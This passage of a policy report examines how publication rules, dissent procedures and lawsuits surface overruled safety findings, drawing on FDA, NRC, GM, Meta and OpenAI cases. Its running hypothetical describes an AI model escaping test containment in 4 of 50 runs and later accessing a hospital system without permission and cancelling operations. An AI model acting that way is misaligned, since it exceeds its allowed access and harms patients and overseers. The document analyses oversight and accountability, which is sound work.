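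Management can no longer just read her report and release on schedule. It can have engineers find the cause or ask the regulator to overrule her. Either way, the regulator learns of the finding before release, and she can phone her adviser there to explain the trials. If a supervisor threatens her job to get her signature, she must report the threat to the company, which must tell the regulator.

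Her position is weaker if the standard requires only "adequate containment". Management could argue that a badly configured test environment caused the escapes, and the regulator would need to examine the trials before deciding. The company would still lack its certificate in the meantime, so she would get the delay she wanted. But the delay would also give management a strong reason to press senior officials for a quick decision, and those officials might overrule her without asking for her side.

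Without a certificate, she could still lawfully warn the regulator before release, but the company could ship the model while officials considered her warning. Her protection would also depend on what counts as her official work. The expert panel criticised FAA staff for asking unit members about matters outside their delegated functions. An AI company could classify the 50 trials as internal research rather than certification tests and argue that her finding was outside the regulator's remit. The law would have to define her role broadly enough to include any test relevant to whether the model is safe to release.

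## Drug reviews at the FDA: publishing findings that were overruled

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new medicines. When its managers approve a new drug against a reviewer's advice, the law requires the agency to publish the disagreement and the managers' reasons. By contrast, the public seldom sees a Boeing engineer's dispute with management, even when the FAA knows about it. The FDA rule is the closest existing model for requiring publication of overruled findings. But it covers FDA reviewers, who are public employees, and not drug company scientists whose own managers overrule them.

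### What the FDA has to publish

Congress added the rule in 2007 as section 505(l)(2) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The text on govinfo requires the FDA to post an "action package" online within 30 days of approving a drug whose active ingredient it has not approved before. The package contains the agency's review documents, the labelling the company submitted, and a decision document from the senior officials responsible. For other drugs, the FDA has to post the package only after receiving a third freedom of information request for it.

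The most useful document for an outsider is the summary review, which is due within 48 hours of approval unless it needs redaction. It must give the conclusions of every discipline that reviewed the drug, record disagreements within the team and how the agency resolved them, and include "an explanation of any nonconcurrence with review conclusions". A director who disagrees with the summary must write a separate review. Once a scientific review is final, neither management nor the reviewer may alter it, though managers can still answer objections they disagree with.

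The package names the employees who took part in the decision only if they consent. The rule also doesn't authorise the FDA to disclose trade secrets or confidential commercial information. It covers only approvals, so if the FDA turns down a drug that a reviewer wanted to approve, section 505(l)(2) doesn't require it to publish that reviewer's objection.

A separate regulation, 21 CFR 10.70, helps ensure that there is a written objection to publish. According to the text on FindLaw, the file on every significant FDA decision must contain the recommendations of individual employees and reveal significant differences of opinion. Anyone who is working or has worked on the matter may add a signed and dated memo with their own views, and nobody may later change or remove it. The memo must keep to the issues and avoid "intemperate remarks". Dissenters at the FDA can therefore also write their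 own account of a disagreement, whereas under the European data protection guidelines the company writes the account of its disagreement with the data protection officer.

### A weaker version at the nuclear regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees nuclear power plants, also has a formal process for dissent, but its managers have more control over what the public sees. Employees and contractors can file a "differing professional opinion" against an established agency position. A panel, normally of three people, examines the objection, and a senior manager then decides. The NRC (2023) directive sets a goal of 135 business days (more than six months) for that decision, and an appeal can add several more months.

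The agency keeps the file non-public until the case closes, then asks the employee whether management should consider releasing it. If the employee agrees, the official who decided the dispute also has the final say on how much to release. People can still request a withheld file under freedom of information law, but they have to know enough about it to ask.

The process seems to have satisfied some people who used it. The NRC (2014) surveyed the 12 filers who still worked at the agency, and all nine who replied said management had heard their views. The survey left out filers who had quit, and the agency acknowledged at the time that it needed to address concerns about "real and perceived negative consequences" of filing.

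### Eteplirsen, 2016

Sarepta Therapeutics developed eteplirsen for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a genetic disease that destroys muscle and usually kills patients between their teens and their thirties. Patients produce little or no dystrophin, a protein that muscle cells need. The drug was supposed to make the body produce a shortened version of dystrophin in the about 13 percent of patients who have a suitable mutation.

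Sarepta wanted accelerated approval, which lets the FDA approve a drug for a serious disease on indirect evidence, such as a laboratory measurement, if the evidence is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. Here the measurement was the amount of dystrophin in patients' muscles.

*Scientific Dispute Resolution Appeal regarding Eteplirsen* (Borio, 2016) describes the dispute that followed. Borio was the FDA's acting chief scientist, and the agency later posted her memo with the summary review. The first trial had only 12 patients. A 2013 article about it reported a large rise in dystrophin. When three pathologists re-read the images without knowing which sample was which, the results were much less favourable. A later trial with better measurements found an average rise of about 0.3% of the normal level.

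Ellis Unger, who ran the office responsible for the review, argued that nobody had shown why such a small rise should help a patient. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, Unger said that five FDA offices, including his own, held that Sarepta had not shown the drug to be effective at the dose it studied.

Janet Woodcock, the director of the FDA's drug centre, overruled them. She accepted that the data were weak, but she thought the reviewers worried too much about approving a drug that doesn't work and too little about denying an effective one to patients with a fatal disease. She also pointed out that accelerated approval is meant to tolerate uncertainty, because the company must run further trials afterwards. Her argument is serious, and the publication rule has the bias she complained of, since it exposes objections to approvals but not to rejections.

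Some of her other reasons were harder to defend. She told Borio's board that Sarepta "needed to be capitalized", because without approval it would lack the money to keep studying eteplirsen and similar drugs. Unger warned that approval would give families false hope and signal that political pressure guided the FDA's decisions.

Unger appealed in July (Unger 2016, *Agency Scientific Dispute*). Borio's board examined the process and found that he had been given an adequate chance to make his case. But it noted that no level of the agency would have formally reviewed the science, and it urged the commissioner, Robert Califf, to conduct such a review or convene outside experts. According to Pink Sheet's *Exondys Approval*, Califf instead deferred to Woodcock, saying that he lacked technical expertise beyond that of the people already involved. The FDA approved the drug in September.

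The papers gave outsiders a detailed case against the decision. In November 2016 the FDA posted more of them, and Clinical Research News' *FDA Officials* (2016) reported that two senior officials had warned Califf there was no scientific basis for the approval. The consumer group Public Citizen posted Unger's 27-page appeal on its website. Washington State's Health Care Authority, which runs the state's Medicaid programme, hosts a copy of the summary review, so the people who decide what the state will pay for could read the objections.

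Califf's memo also led to a call to retract the 2013 article. The journal's editor asked Califf for evidence of an error and dismissed the memo as the product of "internal political squabbling", as quoted in BioSpace's *Saga Continues for Sarepta as FDA Head Calls for Retraction*. Publishing a disagreement evidently doesn't oblige anyone to side with the dissenter, or even to take the dispute seriously.

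### Aducanumab, 2021

Biogen's Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, sold as Aduhelm, divided the FDA differently. Biogen had stopped two large trials early because they seemed unlikely to succeed. Later analysis found a benefit in one trial but not the other. The FDA's clinical reviewers thought the successful trial was good evidence, but its statisticians disagreed.

Tristan Massie, the statistician who reviewed the aducanumab trials, recommended against approval. When senior officials met to discuss the drug on 26 April 2021, only Sylva Collins, the head of biostatistics, argued for rejection, according to the trade publication BioPharma Dive. Patrizia Cavazzoni, by then the director of the drug centre, supported accelerated approval because aducanumab clears amyloid plaques, the brain deposits associated with Alzheimer's. The office that led the clinical review agreed with her, so she was settling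 a dispute between disciplines. Woodcock, by contrast, had overruled most of eteplirsen's reviewers.

The FDA approved the drug on 7 June. It posted the summary review on 22 June, as the FDA's *Aduhelm (aducanumab) Summary Review Memorandum Now Available* (2021) announced. That was 15 days after approval rather than within 48 hours, although the exception for redaction may explain the delay. MM+M's *Memos reveal extent of FDA's internal discord over Aduhelm* quoted the posted memos: "The primary statistical review does not recommend approval."

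Massie had argued that patients on placebo in the successful trial might have declined unusually fast, which would make the drug look better than it was. Peter Stein, who ran the FDA's Office of New Drugs, disputed this in a statement that the agency also published with the review, according to Fierce Biotech's *New FDA papers reveal internal split over Biogen's Aduhelm approval*. Statisticians outside the agency could therefore weigh the two arguments. The FDA later released a larger set of documents, and Endpoints News' *'Biased and misleading'* described a bluntly critical statistical review.

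Outsiders used the dissent in several ways. In *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab in Alzheimer’s Disease*, Emerson (2022) turned the case into teaching material for biostatisticians. The Union of Concerned Scientists cited Collins's memo in *FDA Officials Ignored Scientific Concerns When Approving an Alzheimer’s Drug* as evidence that officials had disregarded their own experts. Other researchers reexamined the trial results to understand why the FDA's clinicians and statisticians had interpreted them so differently.

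The House Oversight and Reform and Energy and Commerce Committees (2022) also investigated the approval, and the FDA's drug centre had to brief their staff. The FDA's unusually close contacts with Biogen during the review were a separate scandal, so the published dissent doesn't fully explain the investigation.

### Whether publication changed any decision

A document posted after approval can influence that approval only if managers anticipate it. But in both cases, outsiders knew about the objections months earlier, because the FDA had discussed the drugs publicly with committees of outside experts.

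RAPS (2016) reported the reviewers' doubts about eteplirsen in April 2016, and the advisory committee voted 7 to 6 against accelerated approval. The aducanumab committee met in November 2020 and, according to Emerson, cast ten votes against and none in favour, with one abstention. Consultants who commented on Alzforum's *FDA Advisory Committee Throws Cold Water on Aducanumab Filing* were surprised by the "complete disconnect" between the FDA's clinicians and statisticians. The FDA approved both drugs anyway. Publishing a finding before the decision would give outsiders a chance to object, but these two cases suggest that a determined official can go ahead despite the objections.

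Internal dissent did delay eteplirsen's approval. In May 2016 Unger and other senior colleagues urged Woodcock to wait for data from the later trial. She asked Sarepta for the data and told the company to expect approval within four business days if they showed a meaningful increase in dystrophin. The data were disappointing enough that she missed that target, and Unger's appeal then took two more months. The objectors therefore got better evidence and some extra time, but they did it by arguing with her in meetings and using the appeals process, and they might well have got both without a publication rule.

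There is even less evidence of an effect on later decisions. Unger had warned that eteplirsen would set a precedent for approving drugs on tiny changes in a laboratory measurement. The embarrassment of 2016 did not stop the same drug centre from again granting accelerated approval over its scientists' objections less than five years later. However, these are two of the most controversial approvals in the agency's recent history, and if a manager had followed a reviewer's advice because she didn't want to defend the alternative in public, the case would not have become famous.

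The rule also did little to improve the reviewers' working conditions. A member of the eteplirsen team, who asked to remain anonymous, told Borio's board that at least two colleagues had left the FDA or were leaving after the decision and the outside pressure. An agency that must publish dissent can still fail to collect some of it. The same reviewer knew the scientific literature Woodcock relied on and had criticisms of her draft, but didn't send them because Woodcock seemed to have made up her mind.

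### What AI developers publish by choice

Neither SB 53 nor the EU's Code of Practice requires an AI company to publish an employee's objection to a release, but a company can choose to publish internal criticism. In October 2025 Anthropic released a report on the risk of sabotage by its models, along with separate reviews by an internal team and METR. Both reviewers accepted the report's conclusion that the risk was very low but criticised parts of the argument. This is a useful precedent, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic would publish a reviewer's recommendation to hold a model back.

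Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. The company's leaders can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. An FDA-style rule would also require OpenAI to publish any recommendation its leaders rejected, along with their reasons.

### Dangerous details, trade secrets and silence

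AI companies could reasonably object that such a duty would expose hazardous details, such as how to repeat an escape, and trade secrets about how they train their models.

Redaction can deal with much of this. Outsiders can judge a release decision reasonably well if they know how many trials failed, what the safety staff recommended and why management disagreed. None of that explains how to repeat an escape. The FDA's rule bars it from publishing trade secrets, yet the posted papers on eteplirsen still included the dystrophin figures at the centre of the dispute. The NRC handles information about the security of nuclear plants and can still release redacted case files.

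But the FDA redacts documents about other companies' products, whereas an AI company would be redacting criticism of its own. It could remove an embarrassing sentence by claiming that publishing it would be hazardous. A duty to keep the unredacted text, like the one in SB 53, would help only if a regulator compared the two versions from time to time.

A delay before publication would give engineers time to fix a flaw, but it would also let the company launch the model without awkward questions. One compromise, based on the FDA's two deadlines, would be for the company to publish a short notice of the disagreement when it releases the model and the detailed findings a month or more later.

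Summaries are the safest option for the company, but also the easiest to abuse. The office that wrote the FDA's summary of the aducanumab review favoured approving the drug. This mattered less because the FDA also had to publish the statisticians' own review. If an AI company published only a summary, its managers would be describing an objection they had rejected. The person who raised the objection should at least be able to write the summary's description of it.

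Self-censorship is harder to prevent. Unger and Massie wrote blunt reviews even though the law required the FDA to publish them if it approved the drugs, so the prospect of publication doesn't silence everybody. But they worked for the government, while an AI company's safety staff often own shares in it, and a published warning could reduce the value of those shares. Staff may also worry that their words will be used in a lawsuit, so some would probably avoid putting their objections in writing.

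A law could reduce this problem by requiring every developer to state, yes or no, when it releases a model whether anyone responsible for assessing that model advised against releasing it or advised a delay. Oral advice would count, and an employee could report a false "no" as a misstatement.

### The test example with a publication rule

Suppose a law applied the FDA's rule to AI developers, and the evaluation lead's managers released the model on schedule. Within 48 hours, the company would have to publish a summary of the 4 escapes in 50 runs, her advice to delay, and management's reasons for going ahead. Within 30 days, it would have to publish her full report, without the details that would help someone reproduce the escapes.

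If management blames a badly configured test environment, outside researchers can ask what was wrong with it and whether anyone repeated the trials after fixing it. A bank planning to connect the model to its payment systems might wait for the answer. The AI Office would learn of the dispute without a tip-off and could ask for the original records. But the model would already be on sale, and none of them could give her the delay she asked for.

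She may have more influence in the days before the release, when someone has to write the reasons. A manager who could ignore her in private might prefer to run another 50 trials first, much as Woodcock asked Sarepta for more data before approving eteplirsen. But one who sincerely believes the escapes were a configuration error would write that down and release the model.

A stronger law could require the summary two weeks before release. A regulator with the power to block the model would then have some time to do so. The company would object, correctly, that publishing the summary early would reveal its launch date to competitors, but it could send the summary to the regulator first and publish it on release day.

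Publication would not protect her job, even if the company left out her name, so she would still need a rule against retaliation. But a published, dated objection would make it hard for the company to claim it dismissed her before it knew of her concerns.

The company's best chance to avoid all this comes before her report is final. It could press her to soften her advice, as it could under the data protection rule. It could also keep her report in draft until after the launch, because the FDA's ban on altering reviews doesn't apply to drafts. A right like the one in 21 CFR 10.70 would let her put a signed memo on file at any time, even if her managers considered the review incomplete, but it would not help if she had agreed to change her advice.

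## Safety documents in court: General Motors, Meta and OpenAI

AI companies don't have to publish their safety staff's objections, but someone who sues a company can often make it hand them over. This can happen even if no regulator asks the right question and no employee is willing to report. Managers who expect a lawsuit may take a warning more seriously, or they may make sure nobody writes it down.

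### How a warning becomes evidence

A company must preserve relevant documents once it can reasonably foresee a lawsuit. Its lawyers usually issue a "litigation hold", which tells employees not to delete anything relevant. *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged* (Berman, 2026) discusses the federal rule on lost electronic files. A judge may impose sanctions under that rule only if the company failed to take reasonable steps to keep the files and they can't be restored or replaced. A company that routinely deletes old chat messages before it can foresee a lawsuit may therefore not have broken any rule.

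During discovery, the plaintiff's lawyers request documents and question employees under oath. If the company says a document is confidential, the judge can issue a protective order limiting who may read it. The lawyers may then see a safety memo years before the public does, and if the case settles, the public may never see it. Exhibits that lawyers show to a jury usually become public.

In a negligence case, the plaintiff generally must show that the company failed to take reasonable care against a foreseeable risk, and the company will find it hard to call a risk unforeseeable if an employee described it in a dated memo. The memo can also support punitive damages, which punish the defendant instead of compensating the victim. In California, a plaintiff can get them by proving, with clear and convincing evidence, that the defendant acted despicably and consciously disregarded other people's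 safety. If the defendant is a company, an officer, director or managing agent must have taken part in the conduct or approved it.

A warning that reached the executive who approved the release is therefore more useful to a plaintiff than one that stopped at a team leader. This gives executives a reason to act on written warnings, but also to avoid receiving them.

### What a company can withhold

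Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. The Superior Court of the District of Columbia's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* explains that the company has to prove the privilege applies. In *Upjohn* (1981), the US Supreme Court held that the privilege can cover what employees tell their company's lawyers, but not the underlying facts. If the evaluation lead in the test example asks a lawyer whether the release would be legal, her message is probably privileged, but her test logs are not. A plaintiff's lawyer can also question her under oath about how many times the model escaped. Copying a lawyer on an ordinary business memo doesn't make it privileged.

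Companies have sometimes argued for a second privilege, for "self-critical analysis", saying that staff will review their own work less honestly if an opponent may read the review. In 1970, a federal judge in Washington accepted a version of this for hospital staff meetings. But in 1992 the federal appeals court that covers California refused to protect routine safety reviews written before an accident, because companies have plenty of other reasons to carry them out (*Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises*). A California state appeals court rejected the privilege in 1996 because only the legislature can create privileges in California. An AI company in San Francisco therefore can't count on keeping a safety evaluation out of court just because the evaluation is candid.

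### General Motors: a list of words to avoid

In February 2014, General Motors (GM) told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, that the ignition switch in some of its small cars could slip out of the "run" position. The car would lose power, and its airbags might not deploy in a crash. GM eventually recalled 2,190,934 vehicles in the United States. Automotive Fleet's *GM Resolves NHTSA Oversight* (2017) linked the switches to 124 deaths and 275 injuries.

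A lawsuit helped expose the defect. Brooke Melton died in Georgia in 2010 when her Chevrolet Cobalt crashed, and her parents sued. An engineer working for their lawyer compared switches from different years and found that GM had changed the part without changing its number, which made the problem harder to trace. GM settled with the family in 2013 and announced the recall five months later.

In NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2014), GM admitted that it had failed to report the defect within five working days, as the law required. It agreed to pay $35 million, or about $16 per recalled vehicle, which was the maximum at the time for a related series of violations. Slides from a January 2008 GM training session were attached to the order. One slide listed words for employees to avoid in reports and presentations. The list included absurd terms such as "rolling sarcophagus" and "Kevorkianesque", but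 also words that a safety engineer needs, including "defect", "dangerous", "failure", "safety" and "serious".

The slides also suggested replacements:

- "Problem" became "issue, condition, matter".
- "Safety" became "has potential safety implications".
- "Defective" became "does not perform to design".
- "Failed" became a measurement, such as "broke & separated 10mm".

The last replacement is better because "broke & separated 10mm" gives another engineer more information than "failed". But the training also discouraged employees from stating their conclusions. One slide gave "This is a safety and security issue" as an example of an unhelpful comment.

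The slides show that much of the concern came from seeing discovery hurt a competitor. To teach its staff to write differently, GM quoted a memo that lawyers had used against DaimlerChrysler at a trial, and told employees to imagine their words in a major newspaper. The regulator's head at the time criticised the training as part of a corporate philosophy that GM "desperately needs to rethink" (NHTSA (2014)).

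The list does not prove that careful wording delayed the recall, because the session was for engineers who worked on interior trim. Anton Valukas, the lawyer GM hired to investigate, found more direct evidence. An employee who drafted a 2005 bulletin to dealers about the switch told him that GM generally avoided the word "stall" in such bulletins because it might suggest a safety problem that called for a recall. This worry was more about regulators than lawsuits, so a duty to send safety documents to a regulator could also lead companies to avoid such words.

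The consent order required GM to disavow the advice in its training and to encourage employees to discuss defects. It also barred GM from postponing a recall meeting because engineers had not yet found the cause of a defect. These commitments outlast the order's three-year term. A similar rule against delay at AI companies would bar managers from putting off a decision about the four escapes until someone could explain them.

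### Meta: lawyers and research on teenagers

Meta employs researchers who study how its products affect users, and some of their work has become public through lawsuits brought by families, school districts and states. In a brief unsealed in November 2025, plaintiffs' lawyers described a 2020 study called Project Mercury. They said that people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and that Meta ended the project without publishing the result. Meta said it stopped the study because its method was flawed.

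In September 2025, two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, told a Senate subcommittee that the company's lawyers had restricted research on children who used its virtual reality products. Meta responded that the allegations were based on selectively leaked documents and that it had approved nearly 180 studies on subjects including youth safety since 2022. The researchers spoke under oath, but their testimony was not a court finding.

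#### Four documents, three courts

A month later, a judge in Washington, DC, ruled on written evidence of such legal advice. The District of Columbia had sued Meta under the District's consumer protection law. Meta handed over four internal documents containing messages between researchers, then demanded them back, claiming they were privileged. All four were dated between November 2022 and July 2023, when Meta already faced related federal litigation.

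Judge Yvonne Williams of the Superior Court of the District of Columbia read the four documents privately. In two of them, researchers relayed lawyers' advice to remove parts of research about teenagers' developmental vulnerability because government investigators could use the material. The third concerned lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health. The fourth recounted legal advice about a presentation to executives on teenagers' exposure to harmful content.

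Williams rejected the District's argument that Meta had given up the privilege by publicly denying that it buried research. But she applied the crime-fraud exception, which removes the privilege if a client uses a lawyer's advice to further a crime, fraud or similar misconduct. She found probable cause to believe that Meta had followed advice meant to obscure its liability, without deciding whether it had. Meta disagreed with the ruling and said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

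She refused to reconsider in January 2026 (Curley, *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs*, 2026). In July the District's appeals court declined to overturn her orders (MLex, *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential*, 2026). Meta had to show a "clear and indisputable error" (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Case Updates*, 2026), so the appeals judges did not necessarily agree with her reasoning.

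Two California courts considered the same four documents and upheld Meta's privilege. The federal court's reasoning, as Berman describes it, depended on the earlier versions still existing. Researchers had discussed changing a study proposal but left its language unchanged, and Meta had already produced seven versions of the study. The slides for executives did change, but Meta had kept the old versions. The court ordered Meta to hand over the earlier versions so the plaintiffs could see what had changed without reading the lawyers' advice. It left the plaintiffs free to try again if those versions turned out not to exist. Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026) reported on that outcome in June.

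The California state court put the rule more broadly. It ruled that lawyers may confidentially advise on the direction of future research, how to characterise it and whether to publish it, as long as nobody destroys the evidence or conceals it in litigation. *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), filed in support of Meta, quotes the ruling.

The Chamber argues that much of this advice is routine and useful. Lawyers check drafts for statements that go beyond what the author knows, and an employee who loosely writes "this is negligence" may create damaging evidence. That concern is reasonable, and safety reports are better when they separate results from speculation. But a lawyer can also use the same review to remove a well-founded recommendation.

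The California approach gives staff some protection against this, because a plaintiff can compare the evaluation lead's first draft with the final report. But if a company's lawyers advise against running another 50 trials and the company doesn't run them, there will be no results for anyone to request.

#### The verdicts of March 2026

On 24 March 2026, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had violated the state's consumer protection law and imposed $375 million in civil penalties. The next day, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who said the platforms had harmed her mental health. The jury awarded her $6 million, half of it punitive damages, and assigned Meta 70 percent of the responsibility. Meta disagreed with both verdicts. It said it would appeal in New Mexico and was considering its options in Los Angeles.

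Jurors saw internal Meta documents in both trials, but juries don't publish their reasons, so outsiders can't tell how much the documents influenced the verdicts. The verdicts also don't settle whether Meta's lawyers suppressed research.

Internal research alone doesn't prove deception, because a plaintiff also needs a public statement that the research contradicts. In the federal case that state attorneys general brought against Meta, *Order Denying Defendant’s Motion* (2026) records that neither side had identified the statements behind the deception claims. The judge declined to rule on those statements and ordered the states to identify them before trial. The safety reports that SB 53 requires from AI companies could supply such public statements.

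### OpenAI: the testing of GPT-4o

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They alleged that Sam Altman, its chief executive, had moved up the 2024 release of GPT-4o to compete with Google, and that this "made proper safety testing impossible", the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported. Their lawyers said OpenAI had spent a week on testing that should have taken months, according to Time.

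Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, which the family's lawyers filed in October 2025, alleges that employees and executives "overrode recommendations to delay launch for safety reasons". This is the allegation closest to an overruled finding. The complaint identifies these people only as John Does and says that the family will add their names once it learns them. Discovery could reveal those names.

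So far, much of the family's evidence about testing has come from documents that OpenAI published. The family's lawyers cite a later OpenAI safety report, in which GPT-4o scored 100 percent on single-question tests for self-harm instructions but 73.5 percent in longer conversations. They infer that OpenAI had originally tested the model almost entirely with single questions. On the day the family sued, OpenAI wrote in a blog post that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, and the lawyers now call that post an admission.

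The lawyers also cite changes to OpenAI's published instructions for how ChatGPT should respond to users in distress. In *News Alert* (2025), a summary for journalists, they said these changes turned the case from one about "reckless indifference" into one about "intentional misconduct", which matters for punitive damages. OpenAI ran more realistic tests and was candid about a weakness, and the lawyers are using both against it. This shows why a company might publish less.

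OpenAI declined to comment on specifics when the amended complaint came out, but said it continually refines its systems to protect users, according to eWeek's *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen’s Death*. In its formal answer in November 2025, OpenAI denied causing Adam's death and said that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

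Later plaintiffs have made similar claims about the launch. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that Altman "personally overruled his safety team". It quotes an employee saying that OpenAI planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. The Washington Post had published that remark in July 2024. OpenAI said at the time that it hadn't cut corners on safety, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff. The quotation therefore came from an employee who spoke to a journalist, not from discovery.

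The courts have yet to decide whether OpenAI tested GPT-4o adequately. In April 2026, a federal judge let the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, continue a suit alleging that ChatGPT fed his delusions. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* explains that the ruling concerned whether the case could run alongside a state lawsuit over his mother's death. The state lawsuit has joined about a dozen others. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more in October. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* (2026) reported that in December the families were still waiting to learn whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible.

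### The Tumbler Ridge account

Another OpenAI case concerns an attack in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, where an 18-year-old killed eight people in February 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 because of messages about gun violence. About a dozen employees debated what to do, and some urged the company's leaders to alert Canadian police. OpenAI banned the account but didn't contact the police until after the attack.

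OpenAI said the messages had not met its threshold for a referral, which required a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm. It also argued that reporting users too readily could harm their privacy and distress young people. It later loosened its criteria and told the Canadian government it would refer the same account under the new ones. Altman apologised to the town.

Victims and their families sued in British Columbia and California, alleging that OpenAI knew of the danger and failed to warn anyone. The staff debate could be important evidence that OpenAI knew. But knowing about a danger doesn't always create a legal duty to report it, so the plaintiffs must also show that OpenAI owed the victims that duty.

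This is probably the clearest public example of AI company leaders overruling staff on a safety question before people died. The press reported it within two weeks of the attack, well before any plaintiff could have obtained it in discovery. Lawsuits may still reveal the messages themselves, who made the decision, and why. That would help show whether the leaders ignored a serious warning or made a difficult judgement that looks worse in hindsight.

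### What new liability laws would change

A plaintiff can get a company's documents only if their legal claim survives until discovery. SB 53 offers little help because it creates no new claim for people injured by an AI model. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that safety and liability provisions had been traded away and that lobbying by technology companies had weakened the law.

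SB 53 differs most from SB 1047, the vetoed 2024 bill, which would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid causing catastrophic harm. The Attorney General could have sued over deaths, injuries or property damage caused by a violation, and in some cases over an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum penalty would have started at 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. An internal memo advising delay would have been relevant to whether a developer took reasonable care. Under SB 53, the state instead asks whether the company published accurate documents, filed required reports and followed its own framework.

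The federal AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products, so that injured people could sue a developer in federal court for a defective design or a failure to warn. Government lawyers could sue as well, and developers could not use their terms of service to make users give up these rights. AI companies could no longer get a case dismissed before discovery by arguing that software is not a "product" under product liability law.

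If the bill became law, managers would have more reason to expect a plaintiff to read the evaluation lead's report. But the bill doesn't require anyone to write such a report. It could encourage companies to test more carefully, because a plaintiff can also use a failure to test as evidence, but it could also encourage them to train employees as GM did.

### Whether shareholders could use the board reports

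Shareholders can sue a company's directors on the company's behalf. Under Delaware law, which governs OpenAI and Anthropic, directors can be liable if they make no good-faith effort to oversee a serious risk or knowingly ignore warnings about it. Courts call these suits *Caremark* claims, after a 1996 case. Plaintiffs rarely win them because they have to show bad faith.

In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a claim to proceed against directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Managers had received test results showing contamination, but the board had no committee or regular process for discussing food safety. In 2021, a lower Delaware court applied similar reasoning to Boeing after the 737 MAX crashes. Shareholders had exercised their right to inspect company records and obtained about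 630,000 pages, which helped them show that the board had no system for monitoring aircraft safety. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid to the company.

SB 53 requires large developers to send employees' reports to their directors at least once a quarter. Shareholders would struggle to argue that a company following this rule had no oversight system. But directors who receive warnings in these reports could find it harder to deny that they knew about the risks. An evaluation lead who uses the internal channel could therefore influence directors who worry about personal liability, even if no shareholder ever sues.

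However, Delaware courts usually reserve these claims for directors who ignore violations of law. In 2022, a Delaware judge dismissed a suit over the hack of SolarWinds, a software company, partly because the shareholders had not alleged that the directors let the company break a law. A board that approves a lawful release after hearing about 4 escapes has probably made a business decision, and courts rarely second-guess those. The claim would be much stronger if the release broke the company's own framework, because that would violate SB 53.

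Shareholders also now have a narrower right to inspect records than Boeing's shareholders had. Delaware amended its law in March 2025 to focus inspections on a list of formal documents, such as board minutes and materials that the board received in connection with an action it took. If directors discussed the evaluation lead's report and voted on the release, a shareholder could probably request the report. If they received the report and did nothing, the company could argue that the report isn't on the list. Courts can order companies to produce other records in limited circumstances, but emails between managers are harder to get than before. Some private companies also ask employees who receive shares to waive their inspection rights.

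### Whether to shield safety records

If fear of lawsuits makes staff write less, a law could keep some safety records out of court. Congress did this for hospitals in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. Plaintiffs generally can't obtain the reports and analyses of medical errors that a hospital prepares to send to a specialist patient safety organisation, though patients can still get their medical records. The act also forbids hospitals to punish employees who report in good faith through this system.

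This approach protects discussion of a mistake but not the facts about it. An injured patient can learn which drug a nurse gave, while the hospital's staff can discuss frankly why it was the wrong one. Hospitals have sometimes tried to protect more than these discussions. In 2017, the Florida Supreme Court ruled that a hospital could not use the act to withhold records of medical mistakes that state law required it to keep.

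A legal duty to create records would ensure that an AI evaluation lead's objection is documented, and the risk of litigation would give managers a reason to take it seriously. Shielding those records from use in lawsuits would make it easier to write the objection honestly, but it would remove much of that reason unless someone else, such as a regulator, could act on the objection. A regulator would need access to the shielded records, and the power and staff to use them. The same trade-off arises in proposals to give legal protection to AI companies that submit to audits.

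A workable law could apply the two rules to different documents. A company would have to record test results, any advice against release and management's answer, and all of these would remain available to plaintiffs. It could keep its analysis of the causes of an escape confidential if it shared the analysis with a regulator. Companies would probably try to classify objections as analysis, so the law would have to say that this classification alone never makes a recommendation against release confidential. Some employees would still soften their recommendations, but they could at least investigate a failure without worrying that a jury would see every early theory.

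### The test example in discovery

Suppose a hospital connects the released model to its scheduling software. Eight months later, the model accesses a system without permission and cancels several operations, and the delay seriously injures a patient. The patient sues, and the court allows the case to proceed.

Her lawyers would ask the AI company for every document about the model reaching outside systems. They would probably receive the evaluation lead's report of 4 escapes in 50 runs, her advice to delay, and managers' emails about it. They could also question the evaluation lead and the executive who approved the release. If someone had changed the lead's draft to describe "containment anomalies", the lawyers could compare the two versions.

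The company could still defend itself. The patient would have to show that what happened at the hospital resembled the escapes in testing, and that a delay would probably have prevented it. If managers had written at the time that a badly configured test environment caused the escapes, and had checked that explanation, the record could help the company. If they had written only that the launch date was fixed, the record would be very useful to the patient.

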